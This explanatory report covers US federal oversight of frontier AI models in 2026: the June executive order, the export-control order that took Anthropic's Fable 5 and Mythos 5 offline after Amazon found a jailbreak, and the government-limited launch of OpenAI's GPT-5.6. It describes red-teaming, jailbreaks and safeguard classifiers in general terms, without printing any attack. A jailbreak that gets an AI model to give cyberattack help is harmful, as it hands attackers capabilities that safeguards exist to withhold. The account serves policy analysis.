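# AI developers' complaint that US federal regulation of frontier models is unpredictable, and the policy responses

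## What AI developers complained of, and the rules in place by June 2026

No US federal statute requires a company to get permission before releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model, but the government intervened in two releases in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models as a result. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited a new model's launch to a small group of partners. The companies and their trade association objected that officials were deciding case by case. Without published rules, a developer could not tell in advance which models the government would stop or why.

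The complaint, as Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) put it, was that the White House was shaping the industry through "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Paul Lekas, who heads public policy at the Software and Information Industry Association, told Politico that the industry wanted to avoid releases that depend on "an ad hoc process and a one-off license", according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI went along with the limited launch, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default" and asked for a "repeatable process"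 for future models.

Both companies objected to the decisions as well as the procedure. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that they called the government's moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. A company that has lost a decision has an obvious motive to fault how officials reached it, but people outside the two firms objected too. According to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, both opponents of strict AI rules, warned of escalating government intervention while acknowledging that readers might dislike Anthropic's regulatory strategy.

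Technology companies and their allies have a much older complaint, that regulation is too strict and costs too much. A month before the Anthropic order, Lyons (2026) made that case in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Lyons argued that requiring approval before release would burden start-ups far more than incumbents, and that no government programme could certify a model as safe when its own makers cannot predict its failures. On this view, the remedy is fewer rules, with lawsuits to punish actual harm.

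Unpredictable regulation calls for a different remedy than strict regulation does, possibly including more rules. Strict rules can be quite predictable if the government publishes its thresholds and meets its deadlines, and a government with hardly any rules can be very hard to predict. The industry had donated heavily to elect Donald Trump on the promise that he would leave it alone. But executives at frontier companies told Politico that his administration's ad hoc approach did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed, The Next Web reported.

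### Frontier models and how they reach the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the term a "moving relative benchmark", since each new generation of models shifts it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop such models, as do Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Because "among the best" is too vague for a rule, governments define the category by the computing power used in training or by what the model can do. Developers can measure their own computing power, but whether they can predict the result of a capability test depends on whether they have seen the test.

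Releasing a frontier model takes weeks of work after training ends. The main step is pre-deployment testing, in which the developer and outside evaluators check the model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as a malicious user would, looking for jailbreaks (ways to make it do what its safeguards are meant to prevent). Some jailbreaks are narrow, working in specific circumstances and yielding a little forbidden help, while universal jailbreaks unlock a wide range of it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised AI chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. If so, someone has to judge how much resistance is enough, and officials can disagree.

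As safeguards, OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, runs classifiers that check output as the model generates it, and reviews accounts with suspicious activity. AI developers may then release a model in stages, first to a few trusted partners and later to paying software developers and the general public. A government can ask for a delay at each stage, and export controls can apply even after public release.

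### The federal bodies involved

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the most routine contact with developers. It tests models under voluntary agreements. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can examine what the underlying model can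 do.

Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can issue binding orders. It administers export controls, and the regulations define "export" broadly enough to include showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank. The bureau can, without first writing a general rule, send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a particular activity now requires a licence. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China and does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A company's competitors may therefore never have seen the terms of a restriction it is under.

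The Pentagon has influence as a customer and through the National Security Agency (NSA), its signals-intelligence agency. In February 2026 it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that a federal judge concluded the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The White House oversees all of these agencies, and in 2026 the Treasury Department also took a leading role, largely out of concern for the banks.

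### Federal policy from 2023 to the spring of 2026

In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", a term for models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Until Commerce set the technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training plans and cybersecurity, say who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), and hand over the results of red-team tests.

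Developers had to report but did not have to wait for an answer, and they could work out before training began whether the duty applied. In practice, the arrangement was less open than the order's text suggests. The Commerce Department began demanding reports by late January 2024, but it had issued no public notice or proposed rule about them when LawAI surveyed the subject, while the order was still in force.

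Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. A light-touch policy followed. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would also rescind Biden's "AI diffusion" rule, which would have placed export controls on chips and model weights. Later orders promoted AI exports and directed agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a single national standard, according to the timeline in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Throughout this period, CAISI continued to test models by agreement with developers.

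The change came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user directed it to. Anthropic withheld it from the public and, under what it called Project Glasswing, gave access to partners including Amazon and Google so that they could repair their defences first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. By May 7, Fortune (2026) was describing the administration as close to adopting many of the Biden-era policies it had criticised.

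The result was a draft executive order for voluntary review, with a signing ceremony set for May 21. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had telephoned the president that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks passed on a common industry fear that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, in which developers need approval in practice though no law requires it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also lobbied against the order, according to *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

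On May 26, seventeen days before the Anthropic order, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that the opponents had misjudged their own interest. They said officials would still seek access to powerful models, but now through back channels and "on terms set case by case".

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump signed a revised version on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The signed order cut the government's maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had pushed for 14) and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted.

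Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computer networks. Section 3 contains the provisions for developers. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian networks) 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA consults other officials and then decides which models qualify. Biological risks, chemical risks and the amount of computing power are not criteria.

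The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework would let a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer would also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early. Both tasks were due on August 1.

Under the order's text, the 30 days run before release to those trusted partners, not before public release, as news reports often described. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written for Just Security by a legal critic of the administration, points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners-only stage may last. A developer could therefore comply in full and still not know when its model might go on general sale. The order also makes no provision for disagreement.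 If officials and the company still differ over a flaw when the 30 days end, the Brennan Center observed, the company would seem free to go ahead, but at the risk of legal and financial retaliation.

Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may also not know beforehand whether its model meets the threshold, and the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, though it normally can when a federal agency sets a standard. The law firm Ropes & Gray raised both points with its clients within weeks of the signing. A developer may ask about a model early, and officials may share assessments "as appropriate", but this gives developers less certainty than the Biden order, under which they could calculate for themselves whether a model met the threshold.

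Under the disclaimer in Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubted that the order would change much in practice, because most of the large developers already let CAISI test their models before release. The Congressional Research Service saw a weakness in the voluntary design because a major developer could decline to take part.

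### Why an order could not create a licence

The disclaimer changed little, because Trump could not have imposed a licence by executive order. As Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an executive order can announce policy and direct officials in the executive branch, but it is not a statute. A president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to bind private companies at home. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had acted unlawfully when he ordered the seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. The justices rejected the idea that "inherent" presidential power could replace a statute, according to *Trump's December 11, 2025 AI Order*, an article written for lawyers.

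Trump cited no particular statute in the June 2 order. The critic writing in Just Security argued that courts would have immediately blocked any attempt to build a permit system on it. A better-drafted order would have met much the same obstacle. LawAI reviewed the existing laws that a president might use to track and license frontier models, deliberately including far-fetched ones, and concluded that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

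Those laws support narrower measures. Biden based his reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Even that drew objections from Republicans and technology lobbyists, who said the act was about production, not restriction. Export-control law goes further and lets the Commerce Department require a company to get a licence before sharing a particular technology with foreigners.

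Trump's order left agencies' existing powers unchanged. The disclaimer in section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes, and section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have by law. A developer who read both sections in early June could tell that the government could not use the new framework to hold back a model, but not whether the Commerce Department might do so under export-control law.

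## The export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law against two models that Anthropic had just released. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on June 9 and share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that passed risky requests, such as those about hacking or dangerous biology, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations that defend networks or run infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). News reports often call it "Mythos", a name they also use for Mythos Preview, the earlier model that Anthropic had been sharing with selected partners since April. The export-control order named only the two new models.

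Officials knew that the launch was coming. Anthropic said that in the preceding weeks it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, and that together they had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that, according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the June 9 date several times and nobody had objected. Two days after that report, the company went further and said that officials had explicitly approved the release. No published rule defined what either silence or approval committed the government to, and the export-control order came three days after the launch.

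### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak that, by their account, gave users information they could use in a cyberattack, and they told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the finding then reached the White House almost by accident. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about an unrelated matter. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios.

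Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration unsuccessfully tried for hours early that day to get Anthropic to pull its latest model. A source at the company described a 1 pm call giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Both sides agree that the company argued the flaw was minor, and Fable 5 was still running hours after the deadline.

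Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Amodei realised that its terms would force him to take the models offline, and he called back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Fable 5 stopped answering at 9:59 pm. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the time in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, using a script that sent the model a greeting every minute.

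### How an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Export controls usually work from a public list. The Bureau of Industry and Security sorts goods, software and technology into numbered categories, and a company can check whether its product falls into one. No category covered model weights, because the Trump administration had dropped the Biden rule that would have created one, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

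Lutnick sent an is-informed letter, so the licence requirement took effect immediately and applied only to Anthropic. The bureau can send such a letter without publishing a draft, inviting comments or applying the same requirement to competitors.

The letter rested on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Although that regulation concerns particular countries, Lutnick required a licence for every destination and every foreign person. Mayer Brown found no precedent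 for that.

The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their home countries. The regulations treat anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign, along with companies incorporated outside the United States. An engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters therefore counted as foreign, just as a customer in Paris did.

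Americans could in principle have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the order took effect immediately, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company closed both models to everyone. Asking account holders for passports would not have been enough, because businesses build models into their own software, which may send requests automatically on behalf of employees and contractors of any nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to trace every such connection.

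Lutnick's letter repeated the test in the regulation but gave no facts to show that the models met it, so two reports that seem to conflict can both be right. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, said that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters found a reason in the same letter, the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

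He did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, or which controlled products they would help develop. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had to infer that a jailbreak had prompted the concern. The letter did explain how to apply for a licence. The requirement would hold "until further notice".

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for granting a licence or lifting the requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked who in the administration would decide, whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard, and what guidance other developers could use to tell whether they might face a similar requirement.

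### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The order also depended on a disputed reading of the law. The deemed-export rule covers ordinary users only if typing a prompt and reading the reply counts as receiving a "release" of Anthropic's technology. Users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown noted that the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

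In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled technology. Critics of the Anthropic order argue that the bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

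To defend its reading, Commerce could argue that access to a model transfers some of its technology over time, because a rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, known as distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, the argument is difficult to make because the deemed-export rule already exempts compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

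Rozenshtein set out the other defence, which is that the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might qualify. That could justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could. The letter was about the models and did not mention individual answers.

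Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the legal framework "at least facially plausible". Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" and might conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as speech. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

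There was also a dispute over procedure. The four House members had asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported on July 17 that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee there had been no interagency review and none was required. If Kessler is right, Commerce can restrict a publicly sold model without any other department's agreement. Mayer Brown pointed out that the bureau could instead publish a control in a temporary category it keeps for items not yet on the list. That would at least give every developer the same technical thresholds.

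### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do what Amazon had found Fable 5 doing. In the report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company called the bypass narrow and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It argued that if the government recalled a model for every flaw of this size, that would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

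These were Anthropic's own tests, but outside specialists reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios that the official reaction looked "way out of line" with Amazon's findings. On June 14, a group of security executives and researchers published *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), addressed to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the group, according to SC Media. More than 80 people had signed the letter when it was first reported, and DW later counted more than 170.

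The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but said they are "not uniquely good" at it. Many already used other models for the same work every day. They argued that withdrawing the best tools hurt defenders more than attackers, and that Chinese models anyone can download were only months behind. They wrote that some of them opposed regulation altogether, but that if it had to come, they wanted scientific evaluations, a democratic rule-making process, and time for a company to fix a problem before the government acted. The letter carries weight as a judgement from people who do this work, but it is weaker as evidence about the Amazon report, because the signatories describe the research only as they understand it, and many of them rely on such models professionally.

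The administration rejected the comparison with other models. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration until the government's national security systems were "hardened enough". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official in Axios' coverage as saying this could happen within a few weeks.

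The two sides were partly talking about different things. Anthropic's tests measured what Amazon's bypass had produced so far, while officials had reason to consider what the underlying model could do if more of its safeguards failed. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A government that has just learned of such a model might well want time to repair its own networks. Anthropic had accepted similar reasoning when it held back Mythos Preview in April.

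In the days after the shutdown, officials cited both the need to harden government systems and the need to fix Fable 5. These are different conditions for letting a model back on sale, and Anthropic could not tell which one it had to satisfy. A company can work on its own safeguards, but it cannot see how far the government's repairs have progressed or speed them up.

A third possible reason was a dispute over foreign access to Mythos Preview, which had little to do with Amazon. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organizations, many of them foreign, that were to receive the model, and the administration approved it. The company later said it had added about 50 more. One of those was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. News reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency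 export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. The White House said it had first threatened Anthropic with controls over this episode, while a source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the foreign customer without any such threat. The reason Lutnick gave in his letter, diversion to foreign military intelligence, fits this dispute at least as well as it fits a jailbreak.

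Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards a government could use to restrict models. The first covers only models that let an adversary do something existing tools cannot. A government using it would intervene rarely, but would need detailed, current knowledge of what every other model can do. The second covers any model with a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. This standard is easier to apply, but it would make nearly every frontier model a candidate for control. Hoefer takes seriously the argument for it, which is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. Anthropic argued as if the narrower standard applied, and Lutnick did not say which one he was using. Hoefer observed that CAISI already had the means to test models, but that the government had not published which results would lead to which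 restrictions.

William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, doubted that any level of control would be right. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argued that loose controls let adversaries obtain American technology, while strict ones cut off the sales that pay for the next generation and push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. The same problem had arisen with satellites, encryption and semiconductors. Reinsch also doubted that a technical fix to the safeguards would last.

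### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Some observers suspected that the government was acting against Anthropic rather than against a jailbreak, because of an earlier contract dispute. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", without the company's exceptions. After the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, the first time a US company had received that label. It barred the military from using the models and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The administration also ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models.

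A commentator quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* described a finding of likely retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment, apparently referring to the federal judge's ruling against the label. On July 2, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that the company and the department were still in a legal battle, even as Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries. A presidential directive of June 5 had ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

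After the June 12 order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fed suspicion that it targeted Anthropic by celebrating the Pentagon's break with the company, writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". The government also reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", Fortune (2026) reported. Others blamed the company. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, wrote that Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" had caused the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

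A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated" to the order, and several facts support that. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and Bessent, who received it, had earlier worked to repair relations with the company. In an interview released on June 19, Trump said he did not regard Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Within two weeks of the order, the government was also holding back an OpenAI model, although OpenAI had no similar dispute with the Pentagon.

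Comments from the government's side show that Anthropic's manner affected the outcome, though the evidence does not establish retaliation. An administration official told Axios that colleagues who had wanted to give the company another chance now felt betrayed: "They screwed us." A source familiar with the government's thinking said that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Axios also reported that, if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude. A developer can test its model against a technical threshold, but it has no comparable way to find out beforehand whether officials will consider its response serious enough.

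### How Anthropic got the models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. They resumed and soon expanded beyond Commerce to include the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic had come to show that it had already solved the problem, a US official told Axios, but CAISI and the NSA found its changes insufficient and asked for more. The agency heads then gave their approval one by one.

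Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, writing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to alter the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring the model with fewer safeguards first makes more sense if officials cared mostly about who could use it than if they were worried about its power.

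On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Approved US users regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic continued to negotiate with the government over access for other partners in the US and abroad.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that CAISI researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account of CAISI's view fits poorly with the report that CAISI had rejected the company's first fixes. The new classifier also flags more of customers' harmless requests during routine programming.

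Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out the three commitments by Anthropic listed in Lutnick's June 30 letter: to proactively detect and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols and standards for current and future releases. None of them concerns the state of the government's own networks, which officials had given as a reason for keeping the model restricted. In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to set aside staff and computing power for government testing.

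Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, because it said governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The draft would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The draft favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, since a jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same. But any published scale would have let officials and the company argue over a score in their first calls, when they could not agree on whether there was a problem.

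Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Lawyers at Spencer Fane pointed out that the June 30 letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not promise the company notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments bound only Anthropic, and their detailed terms remained undisclosed, so another developer preparing a model of similar strength could not tell exactly what had satisfied Commerce.

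## The government-restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, a model of similar strength. It comes in three versions: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI opened all three to about 20 government-approved companies on June 26 and to everyone else on July 9. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

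### What officials asked for

OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met with the White House about it in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science policy, asked OpenAI to start with a small set of partners while the administration worked out how to test new models.

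On Wednesday, June 24, Altman told his staff about the limited preview and spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder, citing The Information, describes the call as a warning not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies, even though OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials. Agreement with the two White House offices had evidently not satisfied the Commerce Department.

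In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer or the list to be so short. Its public announcement mentioned only "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not imply that they needed approval. However, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reported that the government had to clear customers first. TechSpot noted that the eligibility criteria were unclear, so businesses could not tell how to qualify.

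The reporting describes a request, not a legal order. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release, a White House official objected, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". No law required OpenAI to get permission, but the official's statement is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's call or with a customer list that officials approved name by name. According to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026), OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders.

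### The government's reasons

Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed sources. A White House official told CNN only that the administration was working with the companies on "shared approaches". One source said that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos, according to CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026), a CNN story. Another told Axios that officials had stepped in to make sure a model with this "Mythos-like" capability had adequate safeguards, not because they had decided to regulate more heavily in general. TechSpot relayed another reason, that a staggered release would give US intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

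The test results partly support these reasons. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI still rated Sol below "Critical", the top level of its risk scale. Sol had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but had not built a complete working attack by itself.

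Outside testers reached different conclusions about how much better Sol was at hacking than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI already sold. Irregular, a security laboratory, found Sol equal or slightly better. The UK's AI Security Institute found a larger improvement. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, though the institute cautioned that its test networks were much simpler than real ones. Both results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the general release. The institute's findings give some reason to hold back Sol in particular, but Irregular's give little.

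Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who was about to start a job at OpenAI, called the administration's concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought officials were "likely overreacting", according to The Next Web.

### OpenAI's objection and its reasons for complying

OpenAI complied with the restriction but objected to it in the same announcement. It said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. But it considered a short restriction "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and said it would meanwhile work with the administration on the framework that the June 2 order called for. Altman told staff much the same in his memo, adding that the company had made clear to the government that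 this was "not our preferred long term model".

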